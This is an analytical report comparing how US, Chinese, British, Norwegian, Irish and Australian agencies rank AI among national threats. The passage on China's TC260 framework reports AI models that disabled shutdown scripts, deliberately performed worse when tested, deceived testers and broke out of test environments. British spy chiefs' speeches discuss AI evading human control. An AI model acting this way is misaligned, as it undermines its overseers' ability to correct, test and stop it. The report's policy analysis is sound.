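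AI-made disinformation dropped out of the Annual Threat Assessment between 2025 and 2026. In the 2025 edition, ODNI described pro-China accounts that had used AI-generated news anchors and profile pictures to divide Americans over drugs, immigration and abortion. It expected China to use AI to make its influence campaigns better and harder to detect. The 2026 edition still lists disinformation among Russia's tools but no longer connects it with AI. The closest it comes is to explain that generative AI can produce realistic video and audio.

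Elections may explain some of the earlier attention. In 2024 the agency chiefs warned senators about AI-made disinformation as voters prepared for more than 60 elections, according to The Cipher Brief's *U.S. Threat Assessment* (2024). But the United States also held congressional elections in 2026, so election timing doesn't explain why that year's report omitted the subject entirely. Defense One, a military news site, suggested a political reason. It wrote that in the two years before the 2026 report, the Republican Party and the Trump administration had dismantled efforts against misinformation, including an office at the State Department.

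### Whether AI is a "top" threat

Defense One's headline, *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), is stronger than the assessment supports. The article's opening line calls AI only a "major subtheme". The article then says the agencies treat AI less as a separate danger than as a force that shapes the others, which is a fairer description. It also mistakenly calls the 2025 extortion case a Chinese operation, although Gabbard attributed it only to "cyber actors".

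The word "elevates" is reasonable, because AI moved from scattered passages to its own heading. "Top global threat" is harder to defend. The report's only explicit ranking is its list of top concerns, which covers the homeland and does not include AI. ODNI has no equivalent list for the world. It does call AI "a defining technology for the 21st century", but that describes AI's importance rather than how serious a threat it is.

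AI's place in the second of three chapters does not mean that it ranks high. It comes before nuclear weapons, cyber attacks and the Chinese armed forces, yet major-power competition and weapons of mass destruction are among the top concerns and AI is not. The Arctic comes even earlier, though the agencies are probably less worried about shipping routes in the far north than about Russian warheads.

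Gabbard's testimony is further evidence against reading the report's order as a ranking. She discussed cyber attacks first, then the Arctic, then AI, whereas the report puts AI before cyber attacks. She testified on behalf of the same agencies on the day the report came out, so the order of those two subjects can hardly be a deliberate ranking.

The text supports the claim that AI was more prominent in 2026 than in 2025, but not any numerical rank. Readers can't calculate a rank from it either, because ODNI doesn't give comparable estimates of likelihood and harm for AI and the other dangers.

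### The Defense Intelligence Agency's view

The DIA published a longer account of military threats in spring 2026. Its director, Lieutenant General James Adams, told a House subcommittee in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Posture Hearing* that AI "almost certainly will be the most influential technology for future warfare" because it could improve every part of military power, from electronic warfare and robot swarms to logistics and equipment design.

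Adams ranks AI only against other technologies, placing it above quantum computing and biotechnology. He doesn't compare it with Russian missiles or terrorist groups. This ranking comes near the end of his statement, in the last chapter, so the order of his topics is no better a guide to priority than ODNI's.

The DIA helps to write ODNI's assessment, so the two documents aren't independent, and agreement between them proves little. The differences are more useful. Adams describes AI in the hands of particular adversaries, where ODNI mostly keeps it in one chapter:

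- Russian hackers are adding language models to their offensive operations, which will probably help them automate attacks on American networks.
- North Korean hackers use AI to automate phishing, or messages that trick people into giving up passwords. They also use it to write false résumés and disguise their voices in job interviews.
- Russia has used drones with limited AI for navigation and finding targets in Ukraine since 2023.
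- New open-source AI tools for biology have improved adversaries' ability to do research with both civilian and weapons uses.

ODNI describes some of the same activity without mentioning AI. For example, it reports that North Koreans use false credentials to get technology jobs at foreign companies, but not that AI helps them do it. In Adams's account, AI mainly strengthens hackers, spies and armies that were already threats.

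Adams also reports that states and other groups have used generative AI for influence operations, which makes it unlikely that ODNI dropped AI-made disinformation because the agencies thought the danger had passed. Adams expects more AI-driven robots on the battlefield but does not repeat ODNI's warning about keeping people in charge of them.

### Criticism of the assessment

One objection to Gabbard's explanation of the order of threats is that politics shaped it, and the documents contain some evidence of this. The 2024 edition had separate headings for environmental change and health security. The 2025 edition, the first under President Trump's second administration, dropped both. It was also narrower and moved transnational criminals to the top, as the law firm Steptoe noted in *US Intelligence's 2025 Worldwide Threat Assessment* (2025). In the 2026 foreword, ODNI credits Trump by name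 with sealing the border with Mexico.

ODNI defends the need to choose among threats by writing in the foreword that not every problem in the world threatens the United States directly or matters equally, and it describes its judgements as independent. Gabbard likewise told senators that she was presenting the agencies' assessment, not her personal opinions. Intelligence agencies can also reasonably organise a report around the questions their government is asking, as long as they answer them honestly.

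Montgomery and Yang (2026), analysts at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, offer some support for that defence. In *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, they judged the assessment "sharper and more strategically sound" than the intelligence analysis in the administration's own security and defence strategies. That would be surprising if the agencies had simply copied the White House's conclusions. There is good evidence that politics influenced the choice and order of subjects, but it does not show that anyone changed a finding about AI.

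Carlotta Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, criticised the 2026 assessment for not mentioning AI's role in disinformation and election interference. She also objected that it does not name Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, two Chinese hacking campaigns against American infrastructure and telecommunications. ODNI named both in 2025, and Adams named both in 2026. The assessment still warns, in less detail, that China is preparing access to American networks for future attacks, but it drops the warning about AI-made disinformation entirely.

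Montgomery and Yang also thought the agencies had hedged on current cyber operations, a possible crisis over Taiwan and the situation in Europe. But they praised the report for treating AI and quantum computing as "force multipliers" and connecting them with the defence of critical infrastructure. The report gives little support for that connection. Its technology chapter does not mention critical infrastructure, although the warning about quantum computers and encryption comes close.

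Kozlowskyj argues that the government was cutting federal research on technology while its intelligence agencies were warning that leadership in AI and chips was vital. This criticizes the budget more than the assessment, and the agencies don't set research spending. But it is a reason not to treat a prominent place in the report as proof that the government is acting on the danger. She also writes that the 2026 edition was the first with a dedicated section on technological challenges, but the 2024 edition had a section titled "Disruptive Technology."

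Another possible objection is that the assessment doesn't look far enough ahead to judge AI properly. The period it covers hasn't become shorter, since ODNI used the same sentence about the next year in 2024, 2025 and 2026. But the short period may now affect how it judges AI more than before, because technology changes much more in a year than it used to. A longer view can give AI more weight, as in the DIA's statement, where Adams calls AI the most influential technology for future warfare when writing about how war will change over the next 20 years.

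## How China and other governments place AI

Chinese officials describe threats in white papers, speeches and articles, but the government publishes no scored list of national risks that would show where AI ranks. The fullest recent account of AI is an article by Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, which oversees China's intelligence services and secret police. It appeared on 13 September 2026 in the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Bloomberg called it one of the clearest accounts to date of how China assesses AI's dangers (*China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability*, Business Standard, 2026).

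Chen compares the dangers of AI with one another, but not with war, disease or terrorism. Other official statements about AI's overall importance are vague. In June 2026 People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, described AI as a key variable for national security (*以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展*, 2026). Like ODNI's "defining technology", that phrase describes AI's importance without ranking it against other threats.

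### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen numbers his risks from one to six. The passage is in Jinrongjie's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a reprint by a Chinese financial news site. In his order, they are:

1. **Political security.** Hostile forces use deepfakes, AI-generated text and automated accounts to spread political rumours and stir up antagonism, cheaply and in bulk.
2. **Cyber attack.** AI finds software flaws and helps write malicious programs faster, which lowers the skill and money an attacker needs and endangers critical infrastructure.
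3. **Espionage and leaks.** Foreign intelligence agencies use AI to collect and sift Chinese data, while some Chinese users feed sensitive information into foreign AI products.
4. **Unequal technological development.** Countries that lead in AI hold others back with trade blacklists, export controls, control of industry standards and closed software.
5. **Social governance.** Opaque algorithms and corrupted data can worsen prejudice, automated decisions make it hard to assign responsibility, and the law lags behind.
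6. **Military conflict.** AI helps armies to see, decide and strike more precisely, and is moving from a supporting role to a key one.

On political security, Chen reports that AI products in China had more than 500 million users by June 2026 and that models were processing over 140 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. Those figures measure how widely people use AI, but Chen doesn't name a rumour that spread or a campaign that officials stopped, so readers can't tell how much harm to political security has already happened.

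Chen was more specific about cyber attacks, naming two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new phase. He described what the models can do but did not accuse anyone of using either against China, as Martin (2026) pointed out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. Chen also left out China's own offensive cyber operations. His warning about capabilities resembles one that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued in June.

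Under espionage, Chen complains that Chinese users themselves send data abroad by using foreign products. He also criticises open-source agent tools such as "Lobster", which became a craze in China in the first half of 2026. He says these tools have structural faults that could let outsiders take control of a device or obtain its owner's data. On military uses, he cites the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, where he says AI helped combine intelligence, identify targets and support decisions. In March, ODNI made a similar claim about recent conflicts without naming any.

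Chen mostly treats AI as amplifying existing threats. He writes that it upgrades cyber attack and defence, magnifies the risk of leaks and transforms warfare. Most of the six dangers he describes also depend on a foreign rival. Social governance is the main exception, because a badly designed algorithm can treat people unfairly without one. Loss of control is not among the six, and his closest concern is who is responsible when a system makes a decision automatically.

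Chen doesn't explain the order of his list, so the numbering alone doesn't prove that he considers political security the gravest danger and military conflict the least grave. Some of his strongest language is about war, which he says AI is changing fundamentally. The evidence that he ranks political security first is stronger than the evidence for the other five positions, because putting it first matches a doctrine that Chinese officials have followed for more than a decade.

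### Why political security comes first

The doctrine is "holistic national security". Xi Jinping, China's leader, set it out in April 2014 at the first meeting of the Party's new national security commission. "Holistic" means that security covers far more than armies and spies. Xi (2025), in *A Holistic Approach to National Security*, the published text of that speech and a later one, named eleven fields:

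- political, territorial and military security
- economic, cultural and social security
- science and technology, and information
- ecology, natural resources and nuclear security

AI was not on the 2014 list, although it could have come under technology or information.

Xi called the people's security the ultimate goal, political security "our fundamental task" and economic security the foundation, and he described military, cultural and public security as ways of guaranteeing the rest. In the later speech, from 2017, he added that upholding the Party's leadership is fundamental to national security, so in practice political security includes keeping the Party in power.

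The government restated the doctrine in a white paper in May 2025. The Diplomat's *China's 2025 National Security White Paper* (2025), an outside analysis, predicted that the Party would extend its "absolute" leadership over a wide range of subjects. Chen's article follows the same doctrine. In the opening, Chen tells officials to carry out the holistic approach "unwaveringly" and to build a system for controlling AI risks (trans. Cowhig, 2026). An official who starts from this doctrine will consider AI's possible effects on the Party's authority before its effects on infrastructure such as power stations.

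Chen's ministry has its own reasons for the same priority. It reports to the Party's top political and legal body, according to Martin. Chen blames AI-made rumours on both hostile forces and "individuals with ulterior motives", and he leaves "harmful information" undefined. His category could therefore include what Chinese critics of the government say, which makes it much broader than the foreign disinformation that American agencies formerly described.

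The doctrine explains the rest of Chen's ranking less well. Xi's 2014 formula lists economic security right after political security, followed by military security, but Chen includes no separate economic risk and puts military conflict last. His ministry's work is a more likely reason that cyber attack and espionage rank high, since its job includes catching foreign spies but not fighting wars. A Chinese defence minister following the same doctrine could produce a different list. Chen's ranking may also reflect its audience, the readers of a magazine published by the internet regulator.

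The doctrine explains why Chen counts American export controls as a danger from AI. Xi taught that development is the foundation of security and security a precondition for development. If China can't buy advanced chips, its development slows, and by this reasoning its security suffers. ODNI worries that the United States could lose its lead in AI to China. Each government therefore treats the other's success in AI as a security problem, even if nobody uses the technology for an attack.

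Chen wants more AI as well as tighter control of it. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he called for stronger security reviews, faster lawmaking and a platform to monitor risks and give early warnings. But he also wanted more research into chips and software. Cowhig describes how the government is spreading AI through public services, policing and city management under its "AI Plus" plan. That gives officials more to protect from the faults and attacks Chen warns about.

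On 1 September, less than two weeks before Chen's article, a CAC official told reporters that AI presented five main security risks, according to Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). Chen's agency and the CAC divided the subject differently, so neither list should be treated as the Chinese government's settled ranking.

### Loss of control in China's governance framework

On 14 September, the day after Chen's article, the standards body National Technical Committee 260 (TC260) released a revised framework for managing AI risks. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the committee released it at the opening of China's yearly cybersecurity week, with guidance from the CAC and help from research institutes and companies. The framework, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), covers what can go wrong with AI and what developers, users and regulators should do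 about it.

This is the third version of the framework in three years. Wen Yuheng, a Chinese law professor, explained the changes in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The 2024 version focused on faults in AI and risks from its use, and the 2025 version added wider effects such as lost jobs. The new version pays more attention to agents and to embodied AI (robots and other machines that act in the physical world), because models have moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks.

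Martin reports that the framework identifies loss of control as a "core risk". The Chinese wording is slightly weaker and narrower. TC260 lists agents' behaviour going out of control as one of several prominent risks and includes preventing it in the last of five principles. It also says that AI must always remain under human control.

TC260 divides AI risks into three classes, and loss of control comes up in all of them:

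| Class | What it covers | Where loss of control appears |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Faults in models, algorithms, data and computing equipment | A model gains access without permission, deceives its testers or refuses instructions |
| Application | Harm from using AI, including agents, robots and cyber attacks | An agent with a legitimate task decides by itself to attack a computer system |
| Derivative | Effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics | AI escapes human control |

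Every example in the last column could occur without a hostile state, a criminal or a terrorist. In these passages, Chinese officials treat AI as a distinct threat much more plainly than ODNI does in its two sentences on human control.

To support its warning, TC260 cites industry reports of models that changed or disabled shutdown scripts so they could keep working, and models that deliberately did worse after recognising a test. It also cites reports of models that broke out of a test environment and into real computer systems to improve their scores. The framework doesn't name the models or companies or date the incidents, so they are harder to check than the ones British ministers described to Parliament.

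TC260 writes in its preface that AI has begun to improve itself and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed their ability to predict and control it. Elsewhere it calls for shared international rules on catastrophic risks from AI. Chen's six risks include neither subject, although the same government issued both documents within two days. An AI system that ignores its instructions fits more easily into a standards committee's search for faults than into his ministry's search for enemies.

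The framework still reflects some of Chen's priorities. TC260 lists foreign export controls among the risks to computing equipment, because they could cut off supplies of chips and software. It also calls promoting innovation the first priority, so its warnings about control are not an argument for stopping development. Chen likewise did not mention calls by Anthropic and OpenAI to slow work on the most advanced models, according to Business Standard.

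Version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework puts more emphasis on matching precautions to the level of risk, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). TC260 grades a risk by what people use the AI for, how capable it is and how widely they use it. An AI system that helps hospitals treat millions of patients would therefore need stricter controls than a small company's chatbot. The grades only compare one use of AI with another, whereas a British-style risk matrix could show whether losing control of AI is a bigger danger to China than an earthquake.

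The framework is guidance with no legal force of its own, but Wen expects it to serve as a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise products. Companies that offer AI services to the public must already register them and pass a government security review, so officials could apply the guidance through that process. It is unclear how strictly they will apply it to loss of control. In CNR's report, a CAC specialist acknowledged that China still lacked regular professional testing of models' safety guardrails.

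Neither Chen nor TC260 gives a period over which the risks should be judged. Chen comes closest by linking better AI governance to China's fifteenth five-year plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, as reported in Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026). But that is a timetable for policy and doesn't show when he expects AI-powered attacks.

### Norway's focus on hostile states

Norway's three security agencies publish their assessments in the first quarter of each year, and the government presents them together. The military-run Norwegian Intelligence Service warns of external threats in *Focus 2026* (2026). The police security service, PST, covers threats inside the country, and the National Security Authority publishes a separate report on risk.

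PST's *National Threat Assessment 2026* (2026) covers the year ahead, as does most of the American assessment. It addresses foreign states, extremists and threats to politicians and other dignitaries. PST describes Norway's security situation as the most serious since the Second World War. Its synopsis of the year's threats starts with Russia, China and Iran, followed by Islamist and right-wing extremism, and does not include AI.

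AI is also missing from the six main methods that PST expects foreign states to use:

- cyber operations
- recruiting people as sources
- threatening critics who live abroad
- influence operations
- illegally buying restricted technology
- economic activity that endangers national security

AI could help with all of these, but PST organises its assessment by who is acting and what they are trying to do. If a Russian recruiter used a language model to draft a convincing message, PST would class that as recruitment, much as Britain's register lists an AI-assisted hack under cyber attack.

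The Norwegian agencies do treat AI as an amplifier when they discuss it. Computer Weekly reports that their assessments described threats from Russia, China, Iran and others that AI had made more formidable, and that Norway's oil and gas industry was preparing for cyber attacks. PST also writes that commercial contractors have greatly increased the capacity of Chinese intelligence services to operate online. A government trying to reduce the danger from China would have to address those contractors as well as AI.

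PST defines a threat as an intention that could lead to harm, held by someone with the capability to cause it. This covers a Russian saboteur but excludes floods and accidents, which belong in a different kind of review. It covers loss of control only if an AI system can have intentions. TC260 writes that agents may form an "intent" to attack by themselves. If PST accepted that description, it could count an agent with access to a power station as a threat, rather than as a dangerous weakness in the station's defences.

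The definition also limits what a reader can conclude from AI's low profile. PST gives AI no rating that could be compared with those of other dangers, because it uses its standard probability terms only for political violence and its five-level scale only for terrorism. Even Russian sabotage, which PST considers possible in 2026, has no rating.

### Ireland, where AI is also something to protect

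Irish officials have gone further than PST in naming AI as a risk, but only within cybersecurity. Ireland's National Cyber Risk Assessment identified AI as a systemic risk, according to the later *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026). NCSC-IE, the country's cybersecurity agency, wrote the 2026 document to help public bodies use AI safely. It covers an AI system's life from design to retirement instead of a fixed period such as one or five years.

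NCSC-IE reviewed research, surveyed public bodies and interviewed some of their staff. Most of the organisations planned to use more AI within twelve months, but few had monitoring designed for AI. Many struggled to find people with the right skills and worried about staff using AI tools without approval. These findings describe a more immediate danger than general warnings about future technology do, but they measure how ready organisations are, not how often attacks succeed.

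The agency counts criminals and foreign states among the attackers, as its British and American counterparts do. Unusually, it also lists AI agents among the assets at risk, alongside citizens' data and computer networks. An agent may hold passwords and have permission to change records, so an attacker who takes it over can use its access to steal data or disrupt services. The more work an Irish department gives its agents, the more damage such an attack could do, so a country's risk from AI can grow even if its enemies become no stronger.

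NCSC-IE fully supports the use of AI in public services, and it doesn't compare the cyber risks with war, terrorism or disease. The Irish agency was asking how to use a technology safely, while PST was asking which foreign states and extremists might attack. So although "systemic risk" sounds more serious than the wording in the Norwegian synopsis, which doesn't mention AI, it doesn't show that Ireland fears AI more than Norway does.

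### Australia's unofficial scores

Australia had no national risk assessment as of September 2025, according to The Strategist, so AI had no official rank there. The Australian study that borrowed Britain's method tried to fill the gap. Its 64 experts considered five dangers over the next five years:

- agents that do their work badly or make things up
- agents that exceed their authority
- misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter
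- easier access to dangerous capabilities, such as making biological weapons
- loss of control by an AI laboratory

For each danger, they estimated the chance of at least "moderate" harm, meaning more than nine deaths or $20 million in costs, and how bad the harm would be if it happened. They ranked access to dangerous capabilities first, with a 40 to 50 per cent chance of such harm and an estimated severity of 201 to 1,000 deaths, or $2 billion to $20 billion in damage, a year. They gave loss of control a 10 to 20 per cent chance. Depending on the danger, between 78 and 93 per cent of them thought the government's existing measures were inadequate.

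On the British scale, a 10 to 20 per cent chance over five years scores 4 for likelihood, the same as a pandemic. The Strategist concluded that loss of control would also have consequences comparable to a pandemic's. But the Australian percentage covers every outcome of moderate harm or worse, while British officials score one severe pandemic scenario. A 15 per cent chance of an accident that kills at least ten people is much less alarming than the same chance of a catastrophic pandemic. The study gives stronger support for putting loss of control on a national register than for ranking it at any exact position.

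The top result depends on the time horizon. A chance of 40 to 50 per cent scores 5 on the British scale, but British officials judge malicious risks over two years. If the yearly chance were steady over the five years, the chance over two years would be about 18 to 24 per cent, which scores 4. It would be lower if the danger grew over time, as the experts might expect with AI improving so quickly.

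The scores came from a panel of specialists in AI and governance, who may take AI's dangers more seriously than other people do. They didn't score pandemics or terrorism themselves, and relied on British figures for the comparison. A panel that judged all the dangers together would give a fairer ranking, though it would need experts on disease, defence and infrastructure as well as AI.

### The reviews compared

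None of these six governments has published a score that would let readers compare AI with war, terrorism or a pandemic.

| Country | Document | Time horizon | Where AI appears | How officials treat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Chen's article, September 2026 | None given | Throughout, as six risks | Unscored; mostly an amplifier |
| China | AI governance framework, September 2026 | None given | Throughout, in three classes of risk | Graded by use, with no national score; loss of control is a distinct threat |
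| United States | Annual Threat Assessment, March 2026 | Mainly one year | Own heading in the technology chapter, but not a top homeland concern | Unscored; mainly a contest with China, with a brief warning about human control |
| Britain | National Risk Register, July 2026 | Two years for malicious risks, five for others | Among chronic risks, outside the matrix | Unscored; a chronic risk that worsens emergencies |
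| Norway | PST's threat assessment, 2026 | One year | Outside the synopsis and the six main methods | Unscored; an amplifier in the agencies' wider reporting |
| Ireland | Public-sector AI risk assessment, 2026 | The life of an AI system | Throughout, as a cyber risk | A systemic cyber risk, with no rank among national threats |
| Australia | No national risk assessment as of September 2025 | None | No official place | Unofficial experts scored five AI threats over five years |

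A country's main adversary explains some of the differences in how governments rank AI. Norway shares a border with Russia and sends weapons to Ukraine, and PST is most worried about Russian spies, saboteurs and ships, which would be serious dangers even without AI. The United States and China are each other's main rivals in AI, so both governments write a good deal about chips, industry and technological leadership. Chen's choice of two American models as his examples fits this pattern.

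Governments disagree about AI and public opinion because their political systems differ. Chen puts AI-made rumours first because he sees them as a threat to the Communist Party's rule. ODNI dropped the subject from its 2026 assessment, possibly for political reasons of its own. PST lists influence operations among the main methods of foreign states and warns that China will threaten people in Norway to stop them from criticising the Party. Norwegian officials are trying to protect some of the speech that Chen might call a danger to political security.

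The type of review probably matters most, because differences within a country can be as large as those between countries. Chen and TC260 work under the same government and face the same rivals, yet only TC260 gives loss of control a prominent place. In Britain, the science department has scenarios for loss of control, while the national register treats AI as a chronic risk. Differences in adversary or political system cannot explain these contrasts. A Norwegian standards body might well write about AI much as TC260 does, and a Chinese counter-espionage report could look a lot like PST's.

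## What intelligence chiefs say between reviews

Governments revise their main threat reviews at most once a year, and officials' judgements of AI have changed faster than that. Speeches and joint statements by the heads of intelligence and cyber agencies show some of the changes between reviews.

AI quickly became more prominent in MI5's yearly speeches. The summary MI5 published with *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update* (2022) named terrorism, Russia, China and Iran, but not AI. The 2025 speech had a separate passage on AI, and in 2026 McCallum announced a new centre to study it.

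### McCallum's warning in October 2025

In *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, McCallum (2025) left AI until near the end and introduced it as "one last risk I can't ignore". He first said that would-be terrorists were already trying to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and reconnaissance, and that states were using it to manipulate elections and improve their cyber attacks. He then turned to "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control", which is close to a definition of loss of control.

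He called this a potential future risk, said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" and described himself as mostly an optimist about technology. He said AI might never "mean" harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm.

McCallum did not ask companies or Parliament to do anything about AI. He said only that people would expect MI5, the electronic intelligence agency GCHQ and the AI Security Institute to be thinking about how to defend the country in the years ahead. He was more practical about spies and saboteurs, directing businesses to official advice on protecting their buildings, suppliers and inventions.

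The speech is about 2,700 words long. The table gives approximate word counts for its main passages on particular threats.

| Subject | Words | Share of the speech |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | 450 | 17% |
| Russia | 440 | 16% |
| AI | 290 | 11% |
| China | 250 | 9% |
| Iran | 180 | 7% |

Length is a poor guide to how the threats rank. The AI passage is longer than those on China and Iran, but almost a third of it is about how MI5 itself uses the technology, for instance to find the one picture with a gun in it among many. Only about 130 words concern autonomous systems. The Iran passage is the shortest, yet in it McCallum reports more than twenty potentially lethal Iran-backed plots in a single year.

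McCallum explicitly compared only terrorism and state threats, calling the latter a second menace "of equal or even greater scale". He said MI5 and the police had stopped 19 late-stage terrorist plots since the start of 2020, and the number of people under investigation for state threats had risen by 35 per cent in a year. He stressed the danger of AI but gave no figures for it and did not rank it against the other two.

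### The Five Eyes and Britain's cyber agency

On 22 June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning about AI. They put the timescale at "not years, it is months", far shorter than any of the national reviews use. Three weeks later Britain published its new risk register, which gave a general cyber attack the same impact score as in 2023.

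The warning came from agencies that deal with cyber security, so it does not help determine whether AI is more dangerous than a war or a pandemic. Agreement among five governments is some reason to take the warning seriously, but they share a great deal of intelligence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent investigations with the same result would be.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) became more specific in the autumn, when it looked ahead to 2028 in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026). Its chief executive described one of the agency's judgements in a lecture at RUSI, a defence research institute in London. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC thinks attackers will probably use AI by 2028 to exploit known weaknesses in old technology at scale, across critical national infrastructure.

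The lecture also attributed three quarters of cyber attacks on that infrastructure to hostile states, as the title of RUSI's report indicates. In this account, foreign governments are still the main threat, and AI speeds up their work. A 2028 horizon is also compatible with a warning of change within months, because new tools can appear long before attackers use them widely.

In December, less than five months after the register came out, the NCSC published a further warning that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations" (*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, 2026). Officials may raise the likelihood of some cyber attacks at the next update, but until then a business that relies on the public register will see July's scores.

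### McCallum's speech in October 2026

McCallum used stronger language in his next annual speech, on 13 October 2026. He said that history has given people "no experience of facing an actor which is smarter than we are" (Constantin, 2026, *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*). He also said that after 30 years of judging threats, he was "not easy to alarm" (Khanna, 2026, *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*).

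He said MI5 had already caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, and that drones with AI added a new difficulty. Reuters reports that his greatest concern about misuse was that terrorists would use AI to develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens, though he acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

That ranking covers only the ways people could misuse AI. McCallum called Russia the leading aggressor among states and said MI5's work on terrorism and on state threats was "pretty much of equal scale". He did not say how AI ranked against these threats.

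He asked governments to put effective "guardrails" around AI, according to CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026). He feared that fairly unsophisticated attackers could otherwise become more capable. This went further than his 2025 speech, although "guardrails" could mean anything from voluntary testing to a ban on some models.

Most of CNN's report covers other threats, including Russian sabotage in Europe, more than 50 arrests over plots linked to Iran, and Britain's first convictions for national security offences connected to China. McCallum also said a terrorist attack was highly likely. He could cite arrests, convictions and a caseload for these dangers, whereas his most serious warnings about AI concerned events that had not occurred.

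Farah Pandith, an expert on extremism, thought AI deserved its prominent place in the speech. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026), she pointed out that any militant group with internet access can now produce highly personalised propaganda. She was less satisfied with McCallum's brief references to social media algorithms, which she thinks play a large part in drawing young people into violence. Those algorithms are also a form of AI, but security officials pay far less attention to them than to the newest language models.

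### The AI Threat Assessment Centre

McCallum announced the AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC) in the 2026 speech. It is part of MI5 and draws on experts from the AI Security Institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and the National Crime Agency. Its job is to combine evidence from all available sources and "separate the bluster from the realities".

New duties can reveal priorities that a speech leaves vague, because staff who work on one threat cannot work on another at the same time. Two years earlier, McCallum described such a choice in an interview reported in *MI5 forced to ‘pare back’ counter-terrorism work due to rogue states* (2024). He said MI5's resources were "finite" and that growing aggression from states had forced it to make "uncomfortable choices". MI5 had decided that some of its counter-terrorism staff were needed more elsewhere, though he was not saying that terrorism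 had become harmless.

AITAC is weaker evidence of the same kind. Constantin notes that it is MI5's third centre of this type, after those for terrorism and state threats, so AI now sits beside the two largest parts of MI5's work in the organisation's structure. That does not mean it has similar numbers of investigators or cases. Moving a large team from work on Russia to work on AI would have been much clearer evidence of how seriously MI5 took the danger.

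A new centre doesn't always indicate a top threat. In his 2025 speech, McCallum announced one for vulnerable young people at risk of violent extremism, staffed by security officials and people from other public services. He presented it partly as a way to save scarce MI5 resources. A small specialist team can be the right response to a problem that needs unusual knowledge, wherever that problem ranks.

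McCallum said AITAC would give the government "a single version of the truth", since departments might otherwise offer competing views. That could fix a real weakness, because a minister could easily quote whichever view suited their argument. Britain's science department has scenarios for loss of control, its emergency planners class AI as a chronic risk, and its cyber agency issues its own warnings.

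But a single official view may also be wrong, and it can hide disagreement that ministers ought to know about. US intelligence agencies have made public their disagreement over the origin of Covid-19. AITAC could do something similar if its experts disagreed about how soon an AI system might escape human control. That would be more useful to a minister than a compromise none of the experts believed.

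The centre's evidence also depends on private companies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it relies on their goodwill. If a company withheld its most worrying model, AITAC could underestimate the danger.

AITAC could eventually make AI easier to rank. Britain already publishes a terrorism threat level on a five-point scale from "low" to "critical". A similar level for AI would at least show whether officials thought the danger was rising, although they would have to say which danger they meant.

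### Clayton and the US task force

American officials have also continued to speak about AI since their March assessment, which left it off the list of top concerns for the homeland. Jay Clayton, by then Director of National Intelligence, made a public statement about AI in October 2026. But the agencies' next full comparison of threats is not due until 2027, and a director's statement on AI does not replace it.

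The Trump administration has also created a Super Intelligence Task Force. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name doesn't limit the task force to machines smarter than people.

The task force is a sign that the administration considers AI important enough to need its own body, but it is less clear evidence that officials fear AI. In the March assessment, ODNI described AI largely as a competition with China, and a government might set up a task force to win a competition as well as to prevent a disaster. AITAC is easier to interpret because its whole purpose is to assess threats.

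### Metreweli's speech in December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, spoke about AI at the Doha Forum, a policy conference in Qatar. She said "the peril is real", according to ABC News' *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (2026), and told her audience to expect "a period of broad, complex cyber disruption". She mentioned that AI had discovered software flaws, which people had recently rushed to repair before attackers could use them.

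MI6 was also tracking "emerging, potentially catastrophic risks" that rogue actors would use AI to develop chemical, biological or autonomous weapons, or to attack critical infrastructure and the cryptography that protects the global economy. Inquisitr's *MI6 chief Blaise Metreweli warns of 'potentially catastrophic risks' from AI* (2026) leaves the rogue actors out of its headline, so readers can easily miss that a person or group would carry out each attack.

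Metreweli treated loss of control separately, describing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as "imminent". She said people needed mechanisms to stop AI's capabilities from outgrowing humans' ability to oversee or control them. Her wording was considerably more urgent than that of McCallum, who in 2025 had described systems that evade control as a potential future risk.

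Neither "potentially catastrophic" nor "imminent" is a rank. The first describes how bad an event could be but not how likely it is. The second refers to a technical development that might or might not lead to harm, and it gives no date.

Metreweli asked for more than McCallum did. She urged developers to open their laboratories and technology to testing and to keep humans involved in all key decisions, without waiting for laws, which she expected to lag behind the technology. Al-Monitor's *UK spy chief urges collective action over AI 'peril'* (2026) reports that she also told states, businesses and individuals to "act now" and follow their national cyber security guidance.

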